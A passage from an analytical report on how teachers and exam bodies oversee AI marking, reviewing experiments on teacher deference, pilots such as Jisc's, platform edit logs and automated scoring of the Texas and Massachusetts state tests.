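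Goulas and colleagues also conclude that teachers defer to a harsh AI but not to a generous one. The evidence for this contrast is weaker. The interval for generous marks is so wide that it includes 0.30, the effect found for harsh marks. The two estimates differ by 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.28 if they are treated as independent, so chance could easily produce the difference. The researchers do report a statistically significant difference when they analyse both cases in one model, so the contrast may be real. It would be more convincing if they had clearly planned to look for it. The registered plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), was for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. Its public text doesn't mention harsh and generous errors, though part of the entry is hidden and may mention them.

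In ordinary marking, generous errors may even be harder to catch than harsh ones, because the marker has to find the evidence herself. A marker who finds a point in an essay that the AI said was missing knows at once that the AI is wrong, but nothing prompts her to look for a missing point that the AI has credited. The Greek teachers had a list that spared them this search. A department therefore shouldn't assume that its markers will catch generous errors more reliably than harsh ones.

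### What the teachers thought of the AI

After giving their marks, the Greek teachers rated the supposed first marker on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intent and whether they understood the reasoning behind the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to look for the reason behind the deference. Their method, mediation analysis, estimates how much of the label's effect passes through a rating:

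$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is the effect of the AI label on the rating, and $b$ is the relationship between the rating and the gap. For harsh marks, the indirect effect through ability was 0.218, or 73% of the total effect of 0.30. The indirect effect through responsibility was 0.143, or 47%. The shares add up to 120%, so they must overlap.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the harsh AI's mark alone because they saw it as more competent than a harsh colleague. But they also report that teachers rated the AI below the colleague on ability, whether the marking was harsh or generous. If so, $a$ is negative, and the product can be positive only if $b$ is negative too. Teachers who thought the marker more able would then have strayed less from the right mark, which is the opposite of the explanation. The researchers note that harshness narrowed the difference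 in rated ability, perhaps because people take harsh critics to be clever, but the AI was still rated lower.

The order of the questions makes the ratings hard to interpret, because a teacher who has just left a 5 in place may justify her decision by calling the marker competent. Goulas and colleagues describe the analysis as suggestive for a related reason, and it is probably best to treat the cause of the deference as unknown.

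The teachers' average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". Asking teachers whether they trust an AI therefore won't tell a school whether they will correct it.

### Which teachers deferred

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks in some groups of teachers and none that the researchers could detect in others:

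| Group | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.53 |
| Teachers who rated their technological skills highly | 0.49 |
| Teachers under 51 | 0.46 |
| Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate | 0.44 |

The estimates were small and not statistically significant for science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. The researchers and the press both emphasise the obvious interpretation that the people most likely to adopt AI are the worst at overseeing it.

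But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. The intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. A head of department who gave the checking to older colleagues on this evidence would be relying on a difference that may not exist. The humanities result fits the idea that people rely more on a suggested mark when the criteria leave room for judgement, so it deserves a follow-up. It doesn't test that idea directly, because the teachers in every subject had a list of what was right and wrong.

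That list is also the main reason for caution about applying the experiment to ordinary marking. The Greek teachers only had to count the correct parts, whereas a history teacher has to judge whether a paragraph on Austria-Hungary earns credit. This harder work might make her rely on the AI more or form a firmer view of her own. The planted error was also large, the marks affected nobody, and each teacher used the AI only once. Every planted mark was wrong, so a teacher who ignored all suggestions would have appeared to oversee the AI perfectly. In real use, ignoring the AI when it is right can also lead to wrong marks.

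### When students do the checking

In another set of experiments, students did much of the checking. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in four undergraduate courses in 2023–24, with 271 students and 3,080 short answers. GPT-4 marked and commented on 88% of the answers.

For each question, the instructor first marked about ten randomly chosen answers and wrote a comment on each. These examples went into the instructions for GPT-4, together with the question and an explanation of what distinguished a strong answer from a weak one. GPT-4 then marked the remaining answers one at a time, and the instructor or an assistant entered its marks and comments on the course website. The answers the instructor had marked also served as the human-marked group in the experiment.

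Because each answer had only one marker, the trials couldn't measure how often GPT-4 and the instructor would have given the same answer the same mark. Heinrich and colleagues instead compared how strongly a student's performance on other questions predicted the mark for a given answer under each kind of marker. On average, this relationship was about the same for GPT-4 and the instructors, but it varied between courses. In the most extreme case, the marks of students one standard deviation apart on the other questions differed by about 5 percentage points more under one kind of marker than under the other.

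This test can reveal only some faults. If GPT-4 had pulled every mark towards the middle, the gap in marks between good and weak students would have shrunk, weakening the relationship. The average result is therefore mildly reassuring about central tendency bias. But if GPT-4 had taken a point off every answer, the relationship would have stayed the same. Random errors would also have left it about the same, because they raise marks as often as they lower them, for good and weak students alike. A student who lost marks to a random error would have had to notice it herself.

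Any student could ask for a person to re-mark an answer. The new mark could be lower than the old one, which probably discouraged students from appealing without good reason. They appealed only 1.41% of answers, or about 43 in all. The appeal rate was 0.93 percentage points lower when GPT-4 had done the marking. The only consequential appeal revealed that a person had copied GPT-4's output into the website incorrectly.

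A low rate of appeals is weak evidence of accurate marking. A student who misunderstood the question may also misunderstand why her mark is wrong, and nobody appealed because a mark was too high. Heinrich and colleagues add that students at the university rarely contest grades. Appeals can correct a mark that a student can see is too low, but a department that relied on them alone would learn of almost none of the marks that were too high.

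Students also rated the feedback on their earlier tests, and they were about 2 percentage points more likely to call it helpful when a person had marked at least one of the answers. The difference was 6 points among students with below-median admission test scores. These effects are small and went in opposite directions in different courses. The trials give some support to the claim that an instructor who marks ten answers carefully can get acceptable marks for the other sixty. They don't test whether she would notice the unacceptable ones, since Heinrich and colleagues counted students' appeals, not instructors' corrections.

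### Judging before seeing the AI's mark

If seeing the AI's mark first distorts a teacher's judgement, the natural remedy is for the teacher to choose a mark before seeing the AI's, as in parallel marking. Experiments testing this order are small and don't yet settle whether it helps.

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues asked 59 trainee teachers in China to predict the final grades of 25 students from information such as earlier grades, absences and study time. About half of the trainees saw an AI's prediction before giving their own. The rest gave their own first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answer.

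The order made no significant difference to the size of the trainees' errors, but those who judged first were less confident in their final answers. Their lower confidence may be healthy, since people who have committed to an answer are more likely to notice that the AI disagrees. The finding on errors is weak evidence about marking because the trainees never saw any student work, and judging first may help most when there is something to read closely. The researchers also removed outliers before comparing the errors, which could have excluded some of the large mistakes that an overseer most needs to catch.

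An earlier pilot used real essays but only one order. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 English essays by Chinese secondary pupils. They then saw an AI's score, its confidence and its explanation, and could change their marks. The researchers compared all the marks with the official ones:

| Marker | QWK before seeing the AI's score | QWK after |
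|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI alone | 0.73 | – |

The trainees improved significantly with the AI, but they would have done better still by copying its scores. The experienced teachers did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone, but there were only five of them, and their improvement was not statistically significant.

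No teacher in the pilot saw the AI's score before marking, so the pilot can't show that marking first helped. It also had no group that reread the essays without AI, and a second reading alone might have improved the marks a little. Because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's scores, they couldn't tell how often a bad score led a teacher to change a good mark. They leave that question for later work.

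The experienced teachers' marks also became more alike after they had seen the AI's scores. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports the same pattern among the Michigan teaching assistants, who were more consistent with one another when they used the AI's suggestions than without them. This consistency is good for students if the AI is right. But markers who all move towards the same AI mark will agree more even if that mark is wrong, so a department shouldn't treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

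### Explanations, training and two trials without results

Many people hope that teachers will catch more errors if the AI explains its marks. Goulas and colleagues recommend explanations, but their experiment didn't include any. The experienced teachers in the essay pilot rated the AI's explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness and its confidence scores 4.8. But they saw the AI's score, confidence and explanation together, so we can't tell from their marks which of the three had an effect. People can also rate an explanation as helpful when it has misled them, and a fluent reason for a wrong mark might make a teacher less likely to change it.

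Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, in which they planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark several short pieces of work. For each piece, teachers are randomly shown no AI mark, an AI mark, or the same mark with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI marks are right and some are wrong. The trial should fill two gaps in the first Greek experiment. The marks given without an AI suggestion will show how far teachers stray from the right mark on their own, and the mix of right and wrong AI marks will show whether an explanation helps teachers tell them apart or only makes them agree with the AI more often.

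A second trial gives teachers a chatbot instead of a fixed mark. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned for 3,000 teachers to mark one handwritten script each, with the student's name varied at random. A third would work without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant the researchers trained to be either fair or harsh. Varying the names should show whether teachers mark identical work differently depending on who they think wrote it, and whether the AI reduces that difference. The harsh assistant is most relevant to oversight. If teachers who use it give much lower marks than teachers without AI, they are not fully correcting its harshness, even though they can question it as much as they like.

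The planned end dates, in January and July 2026, have both passed, but neither registry entry gives results. In August, Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) still described work on whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' biases as a future project.

No published trial seems to have compared teachers trained to catch wrong AI marks with teachers who had no such training. A school can still train its staff, but it has no experimental evidence that this will help. Megalokonomou told Dolan that she was developing a programme to help teachers recognise when an AI is likely to mislead them. Monash University also lists low-cost ways of changing how teachers use AI among the topics still to be investigated.

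### When it is better not to combine them

All these remedies involve a teacher and an AI working on the same script, but evidence from medicine suggests it can be better to give the whole case to one or the other. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was unsure.

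The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same image. Teachers could make the same mistake if they took an AI's matching mark as independent confirmation of their own, when both marks might reflect the same bias.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists could learn to combine their own judgement with the AI's output properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. In marking, this would mean sending the difficult scripts to people who can't see the AI's marks and leaving the rest to the AI. The essay pilot offers a little support for this approach, since on essays where the AI's reported confidence was low, the experienced teachers reached a QWK of 0.68 and the AI reached 0.55.

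The calculation depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be right. The radiology AI was trained on about 250,000 labelled X-rays and gave a probability for each condition, but a general LLM's confidence has been a poor guide to whether its marks are correct. The radiologists were also more accurate when they could see a patient's history, which the AI didn't have. Several Greek teachers made a similar point about their students, mentioning illness, learning difficulties and missed lessons. Whether these should affect a mark depends on what the mark is for, but an AI that sees only the script can't take them into account.

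## How teachers review AI marking in pilots, logs and surveys

Experiments can show what teachers do with one planted mark in a short survey. In an ordinary term, teachers have more work to mark, and it comes from their own students. Evidence about ordinary use comes from pilots, marking platform logs and surveys. Most of this evidence concerns feedback rather than marks, and it shows what teachers changed better than it shows what they read.

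### Jisc's pilot in UK colleges and universities

Jisc scheduled a pilot from September 2025 to August 2026 to find out whether AI could reduce the work of marking and feedback in a way that staff and students would accept. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* reports 38 participating colleges and universities and names three products made for education: Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. Another strand of the pilot tried general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. In March 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* reported that ten universities were using Graide and five institutions were using TeacherMatic.

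Jisc deliberately set few rules. One required a person to keep oversight wherever AI marked or commented on students' work. The history teacher who approved 120 marks in one evening would have satisfied that rule. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, by its AI specialist Tom Moule, describes two ways staff can follow the rule and still have little control. The first is steering, where the AI's feedback looks like a complete evaluation, so an educator may absorb that evaluation instead of examining the work. The second is minimal checking, where the educator glances over the work and the feedback and clicks "next".

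Jisc gathered these insights from community sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. It doesn't say how many staff were steered by the AI or approved its output without checking, so its posts are evidence that practitioners recognise both problems, but not that either is common. The posts may understate the problems, because staff have little reason to tell the organiser that they skipped the checking, and institutions that volunteer for a pilot are probably more careful than most. But they may also overstate them, because some institutions used the tools only on old assessments, where a careless click couldn't hurt a student.

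### Whether thorough review defeats the purpose

Moule found a logic in minimal checking, though it looks careless. Staff use AI marking tools to reduce their workload, which means trusting the output to some extent. If they examine every essay and comment closely, it is hard to see what they gain from the AI.

The strength of this argument depends on which part of marking takes the most time. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) imagines an instructor who marks 50 economics essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each. She reads 75,000 words and writes 10,000. At about 240 words a minute, the reading takes a little over five hours, and an AI can't shorten that if she still reads every essay. It can do much of the writing, which takes longer per word.

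Jisc's main suggestion is dual marking, in which the educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. She then gives the software her notes on both the work and the AI's draft, and it can produce a second draft. Her notes cover how well the work succeeds overall and what stands out in it, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback. Jisc says that TeacherMatic's features support this order and that staff can build custom assistants around it.

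Jisc gives no timings for dual marking, but a rough calculation shows that the time saved depends on how much AI text the instructor has to check. Suppose Copeland's instructor needs eight minutes to write her 200 words. If she spends two minutes on notes and one minute checking a 200-word draft, she saves five minutes an essay. If the draft is 1,000 words long, checking it takes more than four minutes and she saves less than two. If she also had to read a second draft of that length, she would spend longer than if she wrote the feedback herself. The comparison of psychology essays found that AI feedback was normally three to eight times as long as a human's, so a word limit could matter as much as the choice of product.

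Dual marking protects an instructor's overall judgement better than her judgement on each criterion. An instructor who has noted that an essay argues well but ignores inflation has judged the essay as a whole. If the AI then calls its use of evidence weak, she has no earlier judgement of the evidence to compare with the AI's, so she would have to go back to the essay to check. Marking first also doesn't ensure that she reads the AI's draft; the assistant in the machine-learning course stopped reading the drafts.

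Graide looks for patterns that link features of students' work to comments the educator has already written, then suggests those comments for similar work. According to Jisc, it doesn't use an LLM. The educator has to confirm that each suggestion reflects her earlier judgements, which Moule compares to a master checking an apprentice. This is easier than judging whether someone else's evaluation is sound. But if her early comments were mistaken, the software will repeat the mistake, and she may approve it more quickly because she recognises her own words.

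Moule's other reply is to stop counting on a time saving. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), he suggests that academics might instead give richer and more timely feedback for the same effort. That fits the timed trials, in which students got more feedback and staff saved no time. But it gives up the pilot's original aim, and staff who joined to save time would still be tempted to click "next".

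On 3 November 2026, Jisc published a report bringing together the pilot's evidence. *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), by Student Voice AI, a company that sells analysis of student surveys, says the report concluded that the strongest uses were limited tasks, such as expanding an educator's notes and structuring feedback, with the judgement left to the educator. The summary has no figures for time saved or for how often staff changed a draft.

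This conclusion is close to that of Jisc's *Formative First*, which in May recommended starting with formative work, where quick, detailed comments matter most. Some institutions used the time they saved to set extra practice exercises. Several also noticed that the AI gave slightly different output when they ran the same piece of work again. Jisc replies that educators differ too and that moderation already evens out such differences. That is fair where work is moderated, but a department may not moderate practice work at all.

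### What 117 teachers did with AI drafts

Platform logs can provide the counts that Jisc's conversations couldn't. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,349 AI drafts and the comments that 117 teachers sent. The drafts came from Tutoria, a platform for giving feedback on short written answers. Its users included Brazilian high school chemistry classes and university computing instructors, and some users were taking part in controlled experiments.

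A teacher using Tutoria first tags a student's answer, or parts of it, as correct, partly correct or incorrect. An LLM (GPT-4 in early versions, DeepSeek-V3 later) then drafts a comment based on the question, the answer and the tag. The teacher can send the draft as it is, edit it or replace it.

Teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts, or 77.8%, without changing a word. When they did edit, they mostly shortened the draft, from an average of 48 words to 41, and changed its meaning little. Borchers and colleagues converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, then compared the edited comments with the originals. Identical texts would score 1, and the edited comments averaged 0.88.

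The researchers also removed duplicate comments and sorted the rest by type. About 60% of the drafts that teachers edited gave detailed explanations or strategies, compared with 42% of those they left alone. In a few edits, teachers overruled the AI. One replaced a message congratulating the student with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete, and another added a warning about plagiarism. Those teachers had evidently considered the student's work. But a teacher could trim a wordy comment without looking at the work, so an edit doesn't prove that the teacher checked the comment against it.

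Teachers varied widely in how often they edited their drafts. Half edited fewer than 6% of them, a quarter edited more than a third, and the top tenth edited roughly two-thirds or more. According to the paper's discussion, more than half of the teachers never edited anything, but its results show that 60 of the 117 edited at least once, so 57, or just under half, never did.

Some of those 57 may have seen very few drafts. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so at least one teacher must have reviewed more than 140, and many others probably reviewed only a handful. A teacher who would change 22% of drafts in the long run has a 47% chance of changing none if they see only three. Because the counts are so uneven, the overall figure of 77.8% also depends heavily on a few busy users.

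### Approval or no reading

A teacher may leave a draft unedited because she read it and agreed, or because she never read it. Borchers and colleagues caution that acceptance can reflect time pressure or the effort of editing rather than agreement or trust. It is more plausible that the teacher read the draft and agreed in Tutoria than in most products, because she has to judge the answer before the AI writes anything. When an AI proposes the mark itself, a teacher's acceptance doesn't show that she has judged the work.

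If a teacher edits only drafts that she has checked against the student's work, then

$$\text{edit rate} = r \times w$$

where $r$ is the share of drafts she checks and $w$ is the share of checked drafts that she wants to change. An edit rate of 22% could come from a teacher who checks everything and disagrees with 22% of it. It could also come from one who checks half and disagrees with 44% of that half. A count of edits can't separate the two cases, but other records can help:

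| Record | What it can establish | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the teacher opened the student's work | If she never opened it, she didn't check the draft against it | Opening a file isn't reading it |
| Time from opening the work to accepting the draft | Nobody reads a 1,500-word essay in 40 seconds | A long gap may be a phone call |
| Whether she saved her own notes before the draft appeared | She formed some view of the work first | The notes may be cursory |
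| How many deliberately wrong drafts she corrected | A direct estimate of $r$, because a teacher who checks should want to change nearly all of them | Small numbers give rough estimates, and someone must remove the wrong drafts before students see them |
| A colleague's view of a random sample of unedited drafts | How many accepted drafts another careful reader would have changed | It takes marking time, and colleagues differ |

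Software could record the first three automatically. Time is most useful for identifying reviews too short for careful reading. To show that teachers did check the marking, a department needs the wrong drafts or the second reader. Ten wrong drafts per teacher are too few to judge any individual. If a teacher corrects six, her estimated correction rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. It is better to pool the results across a department, which also makes the exercise feel less like surveillance.

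Borchers and colleagues tried to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. Given one edited and one unedited draft, their best model identified the edited one about 75% of the time (interval 54% to 77%), compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest that better models could direct teachers to the drafts most likely to need revision. But such a model would learn which drafts teachers changed rather than which were wrong. If teachers approve short comments without checking them, for example, the model will learn that short comments rarely need revision.

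### Nineteen teachers in Washington state

Teachers in a smaller pilot reviewed AI scores as well as comments, and they trusted the two to different degrees. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which volunteers from four public school districts and one independent school around Puget Sound spent seven weeks trying out a platform called Colleague AI and suggesting improvements. Two of those weeks focused on assessment. Nineteen teachers used the grading tool on 936 pieces of student work in 33 classrooms, and 13 returned a survey about it.

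Over 60% of the 13 teachers used an AI mark scheme, usually after minor changes, and none reported making major ones. The teachers were more divided on the AI's feedback, which 57% called clear and usable, 24% vague or unhelpful, and 18% incorrect or misleading. With so few respondents, 18% is only two or three teachers.

In discussions and interviews, the teachers valued the comments more than the scores. A marine biology teacher found the feedback fairly accurate but the scores inconsistent. The AI had marked some students out of 20 on a task worth 10. An engineering teacher complained that it deducted points for things that weren't in the mark scheme. An English teacher's students asked her why such positive comments came with such a low score. A teacher who reads only the comments, because she trusts them more, would miss this mismatch.

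The platform's logs show that in the median classroom, 92.2% of submitted work received an AI score. This figure doesn't measure how much marking teachers delegated, since students could also start the AI grading and teachers could give a different grade afterwards. Tian and colleagues conclude from teachers' own accounts that teachers edited feedback and clarified grades instead of treating the AI's output as final. They don't report how many scores or comments the teachers changed.

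In their tally of themes from the discussions and surveys, trouble with setting up assessments and mark schemes came up 29 times, far more than any other theme. The need for human oversight came up ten times and the potential to save time nine. The setup problems would have left teachers less time in a short trial to examine the tool's marks.

### What teachers say about checking

Teachers in the Washington pilot describe reviewing the AI's work carefully. The engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant whose first pass she still reviewed before making the final decision. A mathematics teacher said the AI saved time only if its comments matched how the teacher would respond, because otherwise the teacher had to redo the work. The Tutoria logs show much less intervention, with more than three-quarters of drafts going out unchanged.

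The survey and log findings can both be true, because they come from different teachers using different products, and a teacher can review a draft carefully and change nothing. Edit rates also vary with the task. The instructors who tested CoGrader changed most of the AI's scores and comments on one type of criterion, while researchers were studying how they worked. To find out whether teachers check as much as they say, researchers would have to ask teachers how they review AI marks and compare each answer with the same teacher's logs. No published study seems to have done this.

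No survey seems to have asked a large sample of teachers how often they read the work before accepting an AI mark, or whether their school gives them time or training to do so. The closest evidence on time is the June YouGov poll of British teachers. Kenney reports that half of them said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours, and one in ten said it had increased their workload. The questions covered every use of AI, and few of those teachers used it to mark. Still, the poll shows that teachers who say AI has cut their workload haven't necessarily gained time for checking.

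The nearest figure on training is Gallup's finding that 58% of US teachers had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Guidance is easier to provide than training, so the share trained to check AI marks is probably smaller than the remaining 42%. University staff can lack guidance too. *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026), a report in Imperial College London's student newspaper, describes strict policies on students' use of AI but apparently no firm guidance on how lecturers may use it in assessment, and practice there varies by department.

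Participants in Jisc's pilot had more help than most. Hilary Reid of Ayrshire College said in Jisc's announcement that support from other institutions was one of the main benefits of joining. She also said the pilot had given teaching staff the permission and confidence to explore AI tools, and that use of TeacherMatic at the college had increased hugely. She gave no figure for how much staff checked the AI's output, and greater confidence could make them either better at checking or less inclined to do it.

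### Whether students accept AI marking

Students mostly dislike the idea of AI marking. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes them as "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should be able to use it. Copeland cites studies in South Africa and South Korea that found distrust of AI grading, and other research in which students missed the empathy and personal touches of human comments. Many students also consider AI tools unreliable even though they use them constantly.

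Several institutions told Jisc that students were more accepting of AI as a learning companion than as an automatic assessor. One of the science teachers in Washington asked her students whether the AI could grade all their work. They all said no, because they wanted her to see their jokes and emotions and feared that an AI would work through a checklist. But they liked the idea of an AI grade as a private check before handing work in. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than her own. Tian and colleagues heard about students' reactions only through their teachers, who said that some struggling students gained confidence from early feedback while others found the amount overwhelming.

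The quality of the comments doesn't explain all of this reluctance. Nazaretsky and colleagues, whom Borchers and colleagues cite, found that students rated AI feedback as less credible than equivalent human feedback once they knew where it came from. Libnanews' *IA and school correction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 312 students revised an argumentative text after getting comments from an AI, comments from a teacher or no substantial feedback. Both kinds of comments led to better revisions than no substantial feedback, and their results were equivalent within a margin the researchers had set. But the students knew who had written the comments, and they reported more motivation when it was a teacher. They revised only once, so the experiment can't show whether the lower motivation would eventually affect their learning.

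Being open about AI therefore has a drawback for institutions, although hiding it would be worse if students found out. Jisc required participants to tell students that they were in the pilot and that AI was marking their work. Some institutions asked students to opt in, while others let them opt out. Participants also made a shared pack for explaining the pilot to students.

A proposal in Times Higher Education avoids most of the objections. Educators mark and comment as usual, and students who opt in then get additional AI feedback, which the assessor has reviewed and which doesn't affect their grade. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it adds to the educator's work. If the department later uses AI to save time and tells students that a person still reviews every mark, some will take that to mean a person has read their essay. A marker who approves the AI's mark without reading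 the essay would break that promise, even if the mark is right.

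## Public exam systems that mark with AI

When an exam body uses a scoring engine, most scripts never reach a person, whereas a marker who approves an AI's mark at least has the chance to read the essay. The exam body decides beforehand which scripts people will read, and the other students keep the engine's score unless somebody questions it. Texas, Massachusetts and New Zealand all mark school writing tests this way, but each is likely to catch different wrong marks.

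### How Texas scores its reading tests

Texas tests its school students with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026), the state's education agency began using a scoring engine for written answers in December 2023, and people review about a quarter of the scores. KSAT's reprint of her article, *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), explains that the agency collected thousands of answers that people had already scored, and the engine learned from them which characteristics go with which scores.

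State officials say the marking engine differs from ChatGPT because it doesn't learn from one response to the next. That is a weak distinction, since chatbots aren't retrained on each essay either.

It is less clear which answers people review. The Blaze's *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test* (2026) reports that the engine flags answers for human review when its confidence is low. The article wrongly states that parents pay the rescoring fees, so it isn't strong evidence, but this kind of routing is common.

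The agency says that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The system was controversial from the start, because many students got zeros on writing prompts in the first round. Agency officials gave other reasons for the low scores, including that many of the students were retaking the exam. A change in the overall results can't show whether the engine was responsible. Someone would have to compare its scores with human scores on the same essays.

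A few points can decide whether a student graduates or has to do extra hours of remedial work. The state also grades schools and districts from A to F on how many students reach certain performance levels, and after several bad years the education commissioner can replace a district's elected board.

### Three times as many requests

Districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. They pay $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. Requests for reading tests have grown quickly:

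| Spring | Rescore requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | No figure | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200, with reviews still under way | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | 21% |

The 2025 results come from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, and the other figures come from Menchaca's article.

Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to superintendents telling each other that they can and should ask. Rachel White, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks it shows that educators who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Both explanations could be right, and the growth doesn't show that the engine got worse.

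Cost also affected how many rescores districts requested. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays when the student's total is within one point of the next performance level. These rescores are free, and officials in some districts said this left them with money to request more. One district requested rescores for students who were two points short, because the state was already rescoring those who were one point short.

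### What rescoring shows about the engine

About 21% of the 2026 requests succeeded. This figure isn't the engine's error rate, because districts chose which tests to send and people had originally scored some of them.

The agency also doesn't allow a rescore to lower a student's score, which makes ordinary disagreement between markers look like error. Suppose two careful markers give an essay the same score 70% of the time, and the second marker's score is higher in half of the other cases. Rescoring would then raise 15% of scores even if neither marker was at fault. The share would be larger if schools picked out essays whose first scores seemed too low.

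Rescoring raised about 13,300 scores, or 0.4% of the results from the more than 3.2 million students who took the reading tests in spring 2026. The agency points out that this is a small share, but that doesn't establish much, because people rescored only a small fraction of the tests. If the tests submitted for rescoring were typical, rescoring every test would raise about 660,000 scores. Those submitted were probably more likely than average to gain, so the real number is likely to be between 13,300 and 660,000, which is too wide a range to be useful.

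Another figure, the split between the engine and people, is easy to misread. The engine gave the original score in 58% of the successful cases, and people did in 42%. That sounds bad for the engine until one remembers that it scores about three-quarters of all answers. To compare the two, one needs to know how many of the requested tests each had scored, and the result depends heavily on that:

| Share of requested tests first scored by the engine | Engine's scores raised | People's scores raised |
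|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

If the first row is right, human scores were twice as likely to go up as engine scores. Even then, the engine wouldn't necessarily be the better marker, because routing tends to send human markers the harder answers.

Texas could answer the question fairly cheaply. It could draw 2,000 engine-scored tests and 2,000 human-scored ones at random, have people rescore them without seeing the first score, and count the scores that went down as well as those that went up. An estimate of around 20% from each group would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. At the state's price of $50 a test, this would cost $200,000, about 1% of what the agency says it saves each year. To compare the engine with people fairly, the state would also have to allow for differences in the difficulty of the answers, for instance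 by having people score some that would normally go only to the engine.

Such an audit should cover the whole marking process, since the engine isn't the only source of mistakes. Texas Public Radio (2026) describes a separate annual review that led to higher ratings for nine schools and five districts. The engine had scored none of the answers the state regraded.

### Who can afford to ask

The 2026 figures imply that about 51,000 requests left the score unchanged. Districts would owe about $2.6 million for these requests at $50 each, or between 13% and 17% of the state's claimed saving. The $2.6 million doesn't include the time school staff spent deciding which tests to send.

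Districts made that decision very differently. The table combines Menchaca's figures for Dallas with San Antonio-area districts' responses in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). The fees are calculated from the $50 rule.

| District | Tests sent | Result | Approximate fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | More than 5,100 | 34% raised | $168,000 |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | 597 | 144 changed | $22,650 |
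| Northside | 60 | 3 reached a higher performance level | At most $2,850 |
| Somerset | 4 | 3 raised | $50 |
| North East | 0 | – | – |

Northside used a statistical model to pick out schools where a rescore might be worthwhile, then sent tests from only one. North East sent none, after concluding that rescoring wouldn't improve scores or school ratings. These are sensible ways to spend a district's money, but they make a student's chance of a second reading depend partly on how much a higher score would help her school. A student whose essay was scored two points too low may get no rescore if those points wouldn't move her to another performance level.

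The rule also favours districts that can risk the money. At the statewide success rate, a district that sends 100 tests for rescoring should expect to pay nearly $4,000. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, calls this an "impossible situation", in which districts must either accept scores they doubt or risk the fee. Dallas, which could afford to request rescores, estimates that automatic and requested rescores together helped five of its schools get a better rating. Because rescoring can only raise scores, a district that requests many rescores gains an advantage over an equally good one that doesn't, even if the original scoring was equally accurate in both.

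The automatic rescores reduce this unfairness for students just below a boundary, whose rescores no longer depend on their district's budget. They don't correct scores just above the boundary that may be a point too high.

### The Massachusetts essays

In Massachusetts, a teacher found a fault that the AI scoring system's own checks had apparently missed. A contractor, Cognia, runs the scoring for the state's MCAS tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays received wrong scores because of what the state called a temporary technical issue.

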